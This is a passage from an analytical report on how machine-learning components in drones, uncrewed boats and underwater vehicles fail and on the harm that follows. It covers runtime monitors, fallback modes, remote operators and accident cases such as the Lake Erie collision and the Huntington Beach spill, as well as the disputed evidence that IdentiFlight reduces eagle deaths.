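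| Images | Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected | Reduction in hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Close-up | 82% | 11% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | Close-up and risk hierarchy | 90% | 19% | 0.122 |
| Fog | Close-up | 66% | 20% | 0.099 |
| Fog | Close-up and risk hierarchy | 78% | 30% | 0.091 |
| Motion blur | Close-up | 94% | 51% | 0.026 |
| Motion blur | Close-up and risk hierarchy | 97% | 54% | 0.016 |
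| Shifted pixels | Close-up | 70% | 14% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | Close-up and risk hierarchy | 81% | 25% | 0.053 |

Every monitor made landings safer on average. Even without a monitor, the network's landing spots were much safer than the parachute default's, with a hazard score 0.502 lower on unaltered images. Adding the close-up check increased the total improvement over the default to 0.646.

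The risk hierarchy rejected more unsafe spots in every condition but usually made the final choice worse. With shifted pixels, it rejected 81% of the unsafe spots instead of 70%, yet the benefit fell by more than half. It also rejected more of the safe spots, which left the drone with poorer spots or the parachute. The hierarchy improved the result only with altered brightness. Engineers who chose between these monitors by the share of unsafe spots rejected would mostly have picked the worse one.

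The repeated runs changed almost nothing and took about 35 seconds per unaltered image, compared with 2 seconds for the close-up check. The team suspects the method failed because the network had only two layers that could be partly switched off.

The published rates imply that about 10% of the spots the close-up monitor accepted were unsafe on unaltered images, and about 32% in fog. The drone would use only the highest-ranked accepted spot, so the share of unsafe landings could be quite different. Still, the monitor was least reliable in fog, which also reduced the network's own advantage over the parachute from 0.502 to 0.327. It is not surprising that fog weakened both, because the close-up monitor uses the same network as the component it checks.

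Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems, though their test was small and used artificial disturbances. Later work has mainly clarified what a monitor should do. Dario and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of monitor and judging them by common measures of safety. They apply their scheme to a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. Hodge and colleagues argue that engineers need a plan for every alert, covering the immediate action, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem.

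### Fallback modes

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle may switch to a fallback mode. Stopping is often the obvious choice for a driverless car on an empty street, but it can be the most dangerous choice for other vehicles and in other places.

| Fallback | When it works | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | In open water with little traffic | Under ice or in a shipping lane |
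| Hold position | With enough battery and a reliable position | On a route that other vessels use |
| Switch off the motors | On the ground, or afloat in calm, open water | In the air, or where a current leads to a platform |
| Return to the start | When navigation still works | When a navigation error caused the alarm |
| Land immediately | Over clear ground | Above people, roads or power lines |

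Many underwater vehicles are slightly buoyant so that they float up if the power fails. Under ice, a disabled vehicle would float up against the ice, where it can neither receive a satellite position nor send one by radio. The pipeline design by Aubard and colleagues makes the vehicle surface when its battery is low, so it would be unsuitable under ice.

A vehicle under ice has to return to open water, so the battery level that triggers the fallback must depend on how far away open water is. A vehicle 10 km from the ice edge, travelling at 1.5 metres a second, needs almost two hours to get out, and a fixed limit chosen for open water could strand it. If its position error is 1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that has gone 10 km in and 10 km back may also miss its starting point by 200 metres. This error matters if the vehicle has to find a hole in the ice, but hardly matters if it is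 returning to the ice edge.

In a shipping lane, a vehicle that surfaces or stops becomes an obstacle. A ship's crew may have little chance of seeing it, because most of its hull is under water. Staying deep until it has left the lane might be safer, if its depth control still works. A vehicle that stops its propellers also drifts with any current. To stay above one point on the seabed, it needs power and a reliable measurement of its own motion.

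A drone above a city cannot stop without coming down. Guerin and colleagues worked from safety requirements under which a drone should avoid roads in all circumstances and should not fall near pedestrians without something to slow it, such as a parachute. The landing network can select where the drone lands, which a parachute cannot do, but using it means relying on another learned component in an emergency. Engineers face this trade-off with many fallbacks, because the simple ones do not take the surroundings into account and the more sophisticated ones depend on perception to do so.

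A monitor that checks one image a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000 would trigger the fallback about every 17 minutes. Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive by requiring several alarms in a row before the fallback starts, but this gives a real hazard more time to develop.

A fallback that needs human help can also fail when many vehicles use it at once. If a shared fault stopped 1,000 driverless cars, each of the 70 remote operators mentioned earlier would have to deal with about 14 cars.

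### The Warning Identification Framework

Monitors and fallbacks deal mostly with dangers to the vehicle and to people nearby. An inspection vehicle also has to decide what to do about a danger to the pipeline, such as a possible leak. In their 2021 paper, Spahić and colleagues proposed the Warning Identification Framework for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Specialists use existing knowledge and past data to describe what can go wrong, how often, in what sequence of events and with what consequences.
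2. **Rank the warning signals.** They arrange the signs of each problem from early to late and decide how critical each one is.
3. **Arrange the responses.** They decide what the vehicle should do at each stage, including when it should change its level of autonomy.

The paper also describes how a warning develops through four stages, from the earliest sign that the vehicle senses to a recognised warning that requires action. For a leak, stage one might be a faint discoloration, stage two a larger patch on the next pass, stage three a stream of bubbles and stage four a chemical reading above a set limit. The vehicle could store the first image, return for a closer look at the second stage, alert the shore at the third and start following the plume at the fourth. (The example is invented. The paper gives no such list.)

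This approach is attractive because a rare sign does not have to be statistically convincing. An anomaly detector might filter out one odd patch as noise, but a vehicle can use a ranked list of leak signs to decide whether to take another look, which costs little while it is still there. If the survey team discovers the patch two days later, it has to send a vehicle back.

The framework focuses on known risks that appear in new conditions. Its ranking omits hazards that no specialist has thought of, so the vehicle would still need some general response to unfamiliar situations. The framework also depends on the vehicle recognising each sign, so it doesn't help if the network misses a sign and reports only bare sand.

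Spahić and colleagues presented the framework as an early concept and did not test it. They left it to future research to choose tools for each step and to apply the framework to pipelines. Spahić's later study of seismic records tested something close to the ranking step, but it relied on specialists' existing hazard assessments. Nobody has yet shown that unmanned inspections miss fewer hazards when they use the complete framework.

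### Remote operators

The framework assumes that somebody on shore understands a warning and responds in time. The time available depends on how the operator and the vehicle share decisions. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, describes a scale of control that a European Defence Agency group drew up. In "delegated" control, the vessel reports its intended action and the operator has a set time to veto it. In "monitored" control, the vessel acts first and reports afterwards, and the operator may watch.

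An operator's veto is useful only if it arrives in time. At the 20 km limit of an acoustic link, a message takes about 13 seconds each way. If the operator needs 10 seconds to understand it, the veto arrives after about 36 seconds, by which time a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second has travelled 54 metres. Radio and satellite links are much faster, but onboard processing and the operator's reaction still take time.

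Remote operators also lack the physical cues that a crew on board would have. Lynch (2025) argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships, that this makes them more dependent on the technology while their role shifts towards supervision. The thesis identifies seven factors in their decisions: decision-support systems, trust, transparency, teams, the division of tasks, accountability and situational awareness. Lynch used these factors to develop a method for designing control centres before the ships or their operators exist. The thesis therefore provides design principles but does not measure how well operators perform.

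#### The Watchkeeper crash of 2018

Lynch and colleagues analysed a crash that shows how a remote view can mislead operators. On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper, a British military drone, touched down at West Wales Airport during a training exercise, but its automatic landing system did not sense the ground. As designed, the system abandoned the landing, and the drone began to climb for another attempt. Meanwhile the drone had drifted off the runway, and the crew in the control station saw grass on the video feed.

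The crew concluded that the drone had landed on the grass. Four seconds after the automatic system aborted the landing, one pilot tried to abort it manually, and two seconds later cut the engine. The drone, then about 40 feet (12 metres) up, glided across a road and hit a tree.

Like the software of Amazon's MK30 drones, the crew cut the power because they wrongly concluded that their drone had landed. Another display correctly showed that the drone had abandoned the landing, but the alert was inconspicuous and the pilots were watching the video. The camera was facing backwards to protect its lens, and its designers had not meant it to be used for landing.

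Remote operators made this error, and the published analysis does not attribute it to machine learning. The case suggests that more information is not always better. Lynch and colleagues recommend more prominent alerts, possibly with sound, and careful use of video. They also cite an experiment in which visual and audio feedback improved operators' performance on several tasks, which is a reason not to simply remove the cameras.

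It is less clear how common such mistakes are. Lynch and colleagues cite a review by Oncu and Yildiz of 68 American military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014. Oncu and Yildiz classed 38% of the causal factors as unsafe acts and 53% of those acts as errors of judgement or decision, so these errors made up about a fifth of all the factors. The proportion may not apply to a modern survey fleet, because the drones were military and flew more than a decade ago.

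#### Over-trust and under-trust

An operator who over-trusts a vehicle overestimates its reliability, while one who under-trusts it won't give it tasks that it could do well. Trust calibration is the process of matching the operator's trust to the vehicle's actual reliability.

How much an operator should trust an automated system depends on the conditions. If, for example, a drone finds 95% of defects in clear weather and 60% in fog, while a person inspecting by remote control finds 90% and 80%, the operator should rely on the drone in clear weather and take over in fog. An operator who lets the drone inspect on its own in fog is over-trusting it, and one who always inspects manually is under-trusting it in clear weather. Both errors show in the operator's behaviour, which is useful because trust itself is hard to measure.

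Okamura and Yamada used this idea in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020). According to Spahić and colleagues, 70 participants carried out inspection tasks in a drone simulator, repeatedly choosing whether to inspect manually or rely on the autonomous drone as the weather changed. Okamura and Yamada inferred from these choices whether a participant trusted the drone too much or too little. They detected poorly calibrated trust, and the participants adjusted their behaviour.

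The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulator, where the researchers control the weather and can know how reliable the drone is in it. To warn an operator at sea that they are relying on a vehicle too much, the software must detect that the vehicle has become unreliable. If monitors could do that dependably, much of the problem would already be solved.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, trace how software faults can lead to two kinds of operator mistake. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendations are incomprehensible, the controller may start to ignore them all, or may follow them without understanding them. The underlying cause may be, for example, data near the edge of the conditions for which engineers designed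 the software, or an output that changes with every small change in its input.

If an inspection vehicle's damage score hovers around the alarm threshold, a simple remedy is to use two thresholds. The alarm might start at 0.8 and stop only below 0.7, so that small fluctuations no longer switch it on and off. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in the recommendations that operators accept. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second is probably not checking them. The researchers acknowledge, however, that software may have difficulty detecting when it is near the edge of its operating conditions, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

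### Two collisions with uncrewed boats

In 2024 and 2025, crewed vessels collided with uncrewed survey boats on Lake Erie and in the North Sea. These collisions provide rare evidence about remote supervision in ordinary work at sea, although neither has been established as a machine-learning failure.

#### Lake Erie, August 2024

On 10 August 2024, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating a SeaTrac SP-48, an uncrewed research boat about 16 feet (4.8 metres) long, several miles off Monroe, Michigan. The boat was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it automatically returned to its set position whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. The pilot was supervising it from home, and its navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026).

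At about 19:12 a 45-foot recreational boat hit the SP-48 at about 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the wreck became entangled in a propeller. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) puts the loss of the SP-48 at about $186,000 and the damage to the other boat at $100,000. Observers saw no pollution, according to NOAA (2024).

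In its October 2026 report, the NTSB found that the SP-48 was very hard to see, with only about a foot of hull above water in three-foot waves. Its fibreglass hull probably gave little radar return, and it had no horn. The recreational boat was not using radar or AIS, the radio system vessels use to broadcast their positions, though the rules did not require either on a boat of that size.

The investigators also judged the supervision insufficient, because the pilot was monitoring the SP-48 only passively in an area with regular boat traffic. The boat could not assess nearby traffic or decide to avoid it, so nobody was keeping a proper lookout. NOAA supervised it rather like a vessel that can look after itself, although it could only hold its position.

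A more attentive pilot might not have prevented the collision. At 20 knots, the other boat covered about 600 metres a minute, and with the cameras off and no AIS signal, the pilot had little chance of noticing it. The pilot could not sound a horn, and a radio call would probably have failed because the other operator was not monitoring the radio (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). Better supervision would have required working cameras and enough warning to move the SP-48 out of the way.

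Swanson lists the NTSB's six recommendations:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance |
| US Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations |
| NOAA | Require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate |
| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
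| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac | Make the SP-48 more visible, as far as practicable |

Five of the six recommendations, counting the one on regulations, deal at least partly with making uncrewed vessels easier to detect. A better onboard detector might have allowed the SP-48 to move away, but it would not have made the vessel easier for others to detect. The recommendation on monitoring applies to any remote operation, because a company can easily overestimate how much its vehicles handle by themselves and assign one pilot to many of them.

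#### The sinking of X18

The other collision happened at 12:13 on 19 September 2025, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles off Felixstowe, England. X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed boat, was carrying out an underwater survey. The Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre vessel with six people on board, was taking technicians to a turbine. X18 sank. The Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged bow but returned to port without assistance, and nobody was injured.

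These facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision*, published in September 2026 by the British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The sky was clear, the wind was light and the swell was only half a metre, so bad weather is an unlikely explanation, although the sun was low. The investigators examined visibility and communication between the two vessels, as well as the rules for uncrewed vessels.

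The investigation is complete, but the interim report does not give the causes. It does not say whether X18 had software for detecting other vessels, what its remote operators could see or whether the Iceni Legend's crew noticed X18. MAIB still has to send its draft final report to the parties involved for a 30-day consultation. X18 remains on the seabed, along with any data it did not transmit to shore.

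## How these failures damage the environment

Failures in remote operations can harm the environment in four ways. A missed warning can let a leak continue, a vehicle can start a fire or injure wildlife, a lost vehicle can remain as waste, and a system meant to protect nature can fail to do so. There is good evidence for some of these harms, but much less for machine learning's role in them.

| Route to harm | Best evidence | Part played by a learned component |
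|---|---|---|
| A release continues | Pipeline spill off Huntington Beach, 2021 | None in this case; inferred from the errors of learned detectors |
| The machine does damage | Drone fire in Oregon, 2021 | None shown, since a motor failed; inferred for other machines |
| A lost vehicle becomes waste | Sinking of the uncrewed boat X18, 2025 | Inferred; the cause is unpublished |
| Protection fails | Cameras that stop wind turbines for eagles | Errors documented; their share in eagle deaths inferred |

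### Leaks that continue after a missed warning

The volume V that escapes from a pipe is roughly

V = q × (t_d + t_r),

where q is the leak rate, t_d is the time until somebody detects the leak and t_r is the time from detection until the leak stops. A learned detector mainly affects t_d.

Suppose that a pipe leaks 10 barrels of oil a day (a barrel is 159 litres), too little for the pressure sensors to notice, and that an underwater vehicle passes every 30 days. On average, the leak is 15 days old at the first pass, and the company then needs two days to stop it. If the detector misses the leak with probability m on each pass, and the misses are independent, the average release in barrels is

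V = 10 × (15 + 30m/(1 − m) + 2).

| Chance of a miss on each pass | Average release (barrels) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 170 |
| 5% | 186 |
| 20% | 245 |
| 50% | 470 |
| 80% | 1,370 |

A 5% miss rate adds only 16 barrels to the average release, because the next pass usually catches the leak. A two-day wait for staff on shore to examine the vehicle's data, as can happen at DeepOcean, adds 20 barrels. But the detector may miss the same leaks every time, perhaps because marine growth covers them. If 5% of leaks are undetectable in this way and each runs for a year before oil reaches a beach, the average release doubles to about 344 barrels.

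When a large rupture releases hundreds of barrels an hour, flow and pressure instruments have to raise the alarm, because an inspection vehicle that passes once a month comes too rarely to help. Machine-learning inspection software therefore matters most for small leaks and for damage that has not started to leak.

Learned monitors can miss a large share of what they are meant to detect. *Improving Automated Sonar Video Analysis to Notify About Jellyfish Blooms* (Gorpincenko, French and colleagues, 2021) describes improvements to a system that detects jellyfish from an autonomous underwater platform. The share of jellyfish it classified correctly rose from 12% to 30%, and its false positives fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. Recognising 30% of the animals may be enough to detect a bloom of thousands, but a monitor with the same detection rate could miss a small leak, which may produce only one visible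 sign.

#### The Huntington Beach spill of 2021

A spill off Huntington Beach, California, shows how much oil can escape after a correct alarm. The pipeline carried crude oil 17 miles from a group of platforms to the shore. Its leak-detection software compared the volumes entering and leaving the pipe and raised an alarm when the difference exceeded set limits. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024).

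| Time, 1–2 October 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:10 | The first leak alarm sounds. The controllers keep pumping for an hour. |
| 18:13 | The crew of another vessel sees a sheen on the water and soon reports it to the Coast Guard. |
| 18:58 | A satellite image shows a possible oil slick. |
| 23:30 | The seventh alarm sounds. |
| 00:20 to 02:20 | Staff compare meter readings by hand and find 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing. |
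| 03:30 to 05:10 | A boat crew searches in the dark with a spotlight and finds nothing. |
| 05:11 | The controllers start pumping again. |
| 05:28 | The eighth alarm sounds. |
| 06:04 | The controllers stop the pumps for the last time. |
| 08:09 | The boat crew, searching in daylight, finds a sheen 1.5 miles long. |

About 588 barrels escaped. The American pipeline regulator estimated that only 34 had escaped by five minutes after the first alarm, so an immediate shutdown might have prevented up to 94% of the spill. This estimate shows the limits of the simple formula. If all 34 barrels escaped in those five minutes, the rate was about 400 barrels an hour, and 14 hours at that rate would have spilled nearly ten times the actual amount. The rate must have varied. The pumps ran for only about seven of the 14 hours, and a manual check found a much slower loss.

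The controllers had reasons to distrust the alarms. That afternoon a faulty tank had let up to 100 times the normal amount of water into the pipe, and they assumed that the water was causing false alarms. Lost-communication alarms were also common, with six in one two-hour period. The software also placed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform, because it had to estimate the position from pressure meters at the two ends of the pipe. The crew searched the platform, found no leak and became more confident that the alarms were false. A wrong location can mislead a crew more than no location would, and a learned detector that marks the wrong spot on an image could have the same effect.

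Nevertheless, the company's procedure was to shut down and isolate the pipeline whenever the system indicated a leak. The NTSB concluded that the controllers had too little training to respond correctly. They had received no formal instruction to help them fully understand the leak-detection system, and the company could not show that it had practised an emergency shutdown in any of the previous five years.

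As far as the investigation shows, no learned component was involved. The software correctly reported a leak, and people dismissed the report. The case is still relevant to machine learning because operators have a strong reason to dismiss a detector's alarms if it produces a hundred false ones for every real one.

On 25 January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipeline in a storm and moved 1.2 km of it by up to 32 metres, but nobody told the operator. The previous underwater survey was in May 2020, so a crack had more than eight months to grow before the pipe leaked. The NTSB concluded that a survey after the storm could have found the damage in time. Even a mediocre detector should be able to identify a 32-metre displacement, but only if someone sends a vehicle to survey the pipe.

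The spill closed beaches and fisheries and threatened nearby wetlands, according to Newsday. Courthouse News reports that 116 birds died and the habitat of the western snowy plover, a threatened shorebird, was damaged. Delay has also contributed to much larger spills. In 2010 a pipeline in Marshall, Michigan, released about 20,000 barrels into wetlands and a river, and the NTSB found that the control centre's late recognition of the spill had made the consequences worse.

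### Fires, culled animals and disturbed wildlife

In June 2021 one of Amazon's MK27 delivery drones crashed on a test flight near Pendleton, Oregon, and set a field on fire. Soper and Day (2022), in *Overpromised and underdelivered*, give the sequence, partly from an FAA report:

1. A motor failed as the drone was changing from a vertical climb to forward flight.
2. The safety function that should have landed the drone did not work.
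3. The drone flipped upside down, and a stabilising function also failed.
4. The drone fell about 160 feet (49 metres) and burned.

The fire spread over 25 acres (10 hectares) before the local fire department put it out. The Independent's *Amazon delivery drone sparked fire when it crashed into Oregon field* quotes the FAA report as mentioning only "several acres" of wheat stubble, so the exact area is uncertain.

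The accident began with a broken part, so it was a hardware fault rather than misbehaviour in the sense used here. It is unclear why the two safety functions then failed, and nothing published links them to machine learning. OECD's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crash Causes Oregon Field Fire* (2022) lists the crash as an AI incident because the delivery programme "likely involves AI systems". The OECD's entries on the newer MK30 use the same weak reasoning.

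Other drones have caused fires after different kinds of accident. In 2018 a reconnaissance drone weighing 150 to 200 pounds crashed soon after take-off at Pendleton and set wheat stubble alight (KLCC, 2018). The two MK30s that hit a crane in Arizona in 2025 also caught fire, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating*. Whether a crash starts a fire depends on the drone's battery or fuel and on what it lands on, so we infer that a crash caused by a learned component could do the same damage.

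FAA records obtained by Banse and Sierra (2022) for *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* show that Amazon's test drones crashed almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. Amazon replied that the crashes involved a retired model and that it tests its systems "to their limits and beyond". A closed range is the right place for such tests, but a fire started by a crash could spread beyond it.

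Software that protects people can increase the risk of fire. The emergency-landing network described earlier selects spots without roads, cars or buildings. In a dry summer, an empty field of stubble would meet these criteria, yet it may be the worst place to drop a damaged battery. Engineers could also treat dry vegetation as a hazard, weighted by season.

#### Robots that kill starfish

A learned component affects the environment more directly when it selects which animals to kill. Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and their outbreaks are a major cause of coral loss on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT) developed COTSbot, an underwater vehicle that finds the starfish in camera images and injects them with bile salts. COTSbot weighs about 30 kg, according to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*.

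A robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish by injection can return for one it missed, but it cannot undo a wrong injection. Feras Dayoub, who worked on the robot, said that the aim was to avoid any false positives (Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*). The earliest detector, which looked for a spiky texture, was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too (ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*). If that detector had controlled an injector, the robot might have injected the coral it was meant to protect.

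The developers later switched to machine learning. In the first reef trial, a person had to confirm every starfish before the robot could inject it, according to *The COTS Terminator*. Cosmos reports that the robot then worked autonomously while the researchers watched, and that it performed well.

QUT's developers give an accuracy of 99.4% for a successor, RangerBot, but that alone does not show how many other animals the robot would kill. Suppose that one in 100 of the objects it examines is a starfish, and that it mistakes 0.6% of the rest for starfish. Among 1,000 objects, it would inject about 10 starfish and six other things, so more than a third of its injections would be mistakes. A count by divers after the robot had left would be better evidence.

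A detector can also assist people without killing anything. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes one that helps marine experts identify the starfish while they collect survey data, so a false positive distracts an expert only for a moment. Because the detector has to run on a small computer, the team tried skipping frames and resizing images, and preliminary results showed little loss of information.

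Vehicles can also disturb wildlife simply by their presence. *Robot Goes Fishing* (2023), which uses an underwater vehicle to map where fish gather on coral reefs, notes that such vehicles can change the animals' behaviour and so distort the counts. This would happen with conventional software too, but a learned component makes the disturbance worse if it brings the vehicle closer or keeps it there longer, as in the example of the reward that favoured scraping the seabed.

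### Lost vehicles as waste

An unrecovered vehicle leaves its batteries, plastics and metals behind. The uncrewed boat X18, for example, was still on the seabed a year after its collision. No cause has been published, so the case is not evidence that machine learning played a part. A learned component could plausibly cause such a loss, such as by corrupting the position estimate of a vehicle returning from under the ice.

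Lost robots leave little material in the sea compared with an oil spill. Ten robots the size of COTSbot would weigh about 300 kg, while the oil spilled off Huntington Beach weighed roughly 80 tonnes. But weight is only a rough guide to harm, since a battery that leaks on a coral reef may do more damage than one buried in deep mud.

Recovering a lost robot also harms the environment. If a ship burns 5 tonnes of diesel a day, a three-day search emits about 48 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Leaving a 30 kg robot in deep water could do less harm than recovering it, unless it carries something toxic or is likely to drift onto a reef.

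### Wind turbines that stop for eagles

Some wind farms use cameras to protect eagles from the turbine blades. One such system, IdentiFlight, uses cameras on towers to detect and classify birds, and slows or stops a turbine if an eagle is likely to hit it, which is called curtailment. In a study at a Wyoming wind farm, the system had to be at least 90% confident that a bird was an eagle before it stopped a turbine. By the end of the study, it did so if the eagle came within 150 metres, or if it was within 350 metres and on course to reach the turbine in 15 seconds.

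When a wind turbine's cameras miss an eagle, the turbine is as dangerous to the bird as one without cameras. The failure matters because the operator may have relied on the cameras instead of hiring human observers or choosing another site.

#### Errors in recognising eagles

Duerr, Parsons and colleagues tested IdentiFlight for a year at the Manzana wind farm in California, as reported in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (2023). The system issued only virtual curtailment orders, so the turbines kept turning. Biologists then examined its images of more than 50,000 tracked objects without knowing how the system had classified them. Avangrid Renewables funded the study and took part in the decision to publish it, and two of the researchers worked for the company.

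The original software compared features such as wingspan and colour with a table of known species. A neural network was added during the year, which greatly affected the errors. The percentages here are calculated from the study's counts of individual records, which the system made about once a second.

| Period | Eagle records missed | Other records classed as eagles | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
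| Features only | 9% | 15% | 85% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Same network, oily film on the camera windows | 35% | 9% | 89% |
| New window seals, features could overrule the network | 16% | 23% | 78% |
| Network trained on more images | 10% | 16% | 84% |

The first neural network was meant to stop the system from mistaking ravens for eagles. It did so, but the share of eagle records missed more than tripled. Overall accuracy still rose from 85% to 94%, because over 90% of the records showed something other than an eagle and the improvement on ravens outweighed the missed eagles. By the end of the year, both kinds of error were slightly more common than with the original software.

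The periods fell in different seasons, so the software may not explain the whole difference. A missed record also doesn't mean that the system missed the bird, because it observes an approaching eagle many times. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that a change to a learned component weakened an environmental safeguard in the field.

False alarms far outnumbered useful alarms. Of the virtual orders that the team could check, 850 were for eagles and 5,439 were for other objects, mainly ravens. An earlier winter survey had found over 140 times as many ravens as golden eagles in the region's deserts. Only 13 orders were for eagles that entered the area swept by the blades. Each unnecessary stop reduces electricity output and wears the turbine, so the operator has an incentive to make the system less sensitive.

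Even a correct order to slow a turbine can come too late to protect an eagle. The turbines at Manzana take about 60 seconds to slow down, compared with as little as 20 at another site. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute, nearly the full 1,000-metre range of the cameras.

*Identiflight Result Summary* (2018), from the American Renewable Energy Wildlife Institute (REWI), reports an earlier test in which the system recognised eagles significantly better than human observers did, but other birds significantly worse. Its designers had set it to classify uncertain cases as eagles. The manufacturer now advertises a false-negative rate below 1% (IdentiFlight's *Performance and Validation*), whereas 23% of the eagle records at Manzana were wrong. The two figures may refer to different software, or one may count birds and the other individual records, so a buyer would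 need to ask how the manufacturer measured its rate.

#### The dispute over eagle deaths

The error rates do not show how many eagles the system saves. McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, tried to measure this at the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming. They compared deaths before and after IdentiFlight's installation with deaths at a control site 15 km away that did not have it. After correcting for carcasses that searchers had missed, they estimated that deaths fell by 63% at the protected site and rose by 113% at the control site. If deaths at the protected site would otherwise have risen just as much, the reduction is

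1 − (1 − 0.63) / (1 + 1.13) ≈ 83%.

The published figure is 82%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 89%. About 20 percentage points of the 82% come from the rise at the control site.

Huso and Dalthorp (2023) disputed the result in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*. Their own estimate was a reduction of 50%, with an interval from −159% to 89%. In other words, deaths might have fallen by 89% or risen to about two and a half times their former level. They made four main objections:

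- The study compared a four-year average with a single later year and ignored the normal variation between years.
- One year at one protected site cannot show that the system caused the change.
- The calculation assumed that the change at the control site would have been repeated exactly at the protected one, and the size of that change depended on an arbitrary date.
- Seven of the 42 reported eagle deaths were missing from the data, without a clear reason.

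The original team had already revised its analysis before this critique appeared in print. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, left out the installation period, added data from 2020 and compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site. They also estimated the underlying death rate instead of the number of deaths. The new estimate, based on small counts, was an 85% reduction, with an interval of 12% to 100%. They acknowledged that the first intervals had been "too precise".

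| Eagle carcasses found | Before (4 years) | After (about 16 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected site | 18 | 2 |
| Control site | 7 | 4 |

The periods are the same at both sites, so their lengths cancel out and a simple estimate of the reduction is

1 − (2/18) / (4/7) ≈ 81%.

If two more eagles had died at the protected site and two fewer at the control site, the estimate would be only 22%. A standard approximation for the uncertainty of such a ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is

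√(1/18 + 1/2 + 1/7 + 1/4) ≈ 0.97,

which gives a 95% interval from −31% to 97%. The approximation is rough for such small counts and ignores undiscovered carcasses. But it shows where the uncertainty comes from, since the two counts from after the installation contribute about four fifths of the sum under the root.

McClure and colleagues used an interval that contains the most probable values, which lie near the upper end. Their analysis put the probability of any reduction at 96%, so an interval that left out 2.5% at each end would have included the possibility of no reduction.

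The team replied to the critique in a paper titled *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2023). They explained that the carcasses missing from their data had been outside the search areas or found by chance, so they did not meet the study's criteria. They also objected that the reanalysis ignored the control site, and reported that its method supported the system once they included that site and their original dates.

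The explanation of the missing carcasses is reasonable, and leaving out the control site wastes useful information. But one protected site and a little over a year of later data are too little for a reliable measurement, however they are analysed, and the 2022 paper acknowledges this limitation. The system probably reduced eagle deaths in Wyoming, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The carcass counts also don't show whether the two eagles that died after the installation were misclassified or whether the turbines slowed too late.

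#### Measuring deaths that are rare

Waiting longer at the same site would help only to a limited extent, because the 18 and 7 earlier deaths would leave an uncertainty of √(1/18 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 even with unlimited later data. The estimated reduction would then have to exceed about 58% to clearly rule out no effect. Additional sites would help more because each adds its own counts from before and after.

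Small trials involve too few deaths to measure. Windtech International describes a REWI study of a rival system, DTBird, that included seven turbines at Manzana for nine months. At the Wyoming rate before the cameras were installed, about 4.5 eagles a year for 66 turbines, seven turbines would kill about 0.4 eagles in nine months. It therefore makes sense that the study focused on how well the system detected and deterred large birds of prey.

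A period without eagle deaths can also be luck. In 2025 a speaker from Tasmania's Cattle Hill wind farm, which automatically stops its turbines for eagles, told a conference that the farm had gone more than 18 months without a death. If its turbines killed one eagle a year on average, there would still be a 22% chance of no deaths in 18 months. According to a note later added to RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection tech a success* (2025), the farm's compliance report, published in November 2025, recorded a wedge-tailed eagle killed by a turbine.

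Researchers can get more data by counting near misses, such as flights through the area swept by the blades. REWI planned to compare IdentiFlight with human observers at two wind farms, over two seasons at each, and to use the observations to model how much each method would reduce predicted deaths. This gives a faster answer, but it relies on deaths falling in proportion to near misses. They would not if, for example, the eagles that the cameras fail to recognise are also the most likely to hit a blade.

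## What these failures cost

Losses from a vehicle's misbehaviour range from a few minutes of a reviewer's time to an entire business, and they often fall on someone other than the company whose software made the error. The table lists who usually bears each kind of loss first. Contracts, lawsuits and insurance can then shift much of it to others.

| Loss | Who usually bears it first | Example |
|---|---|---|
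| The vehicle and its recovery | The vehicle's owner | The $186,000 uncrewed boat lost on Lake Erie |
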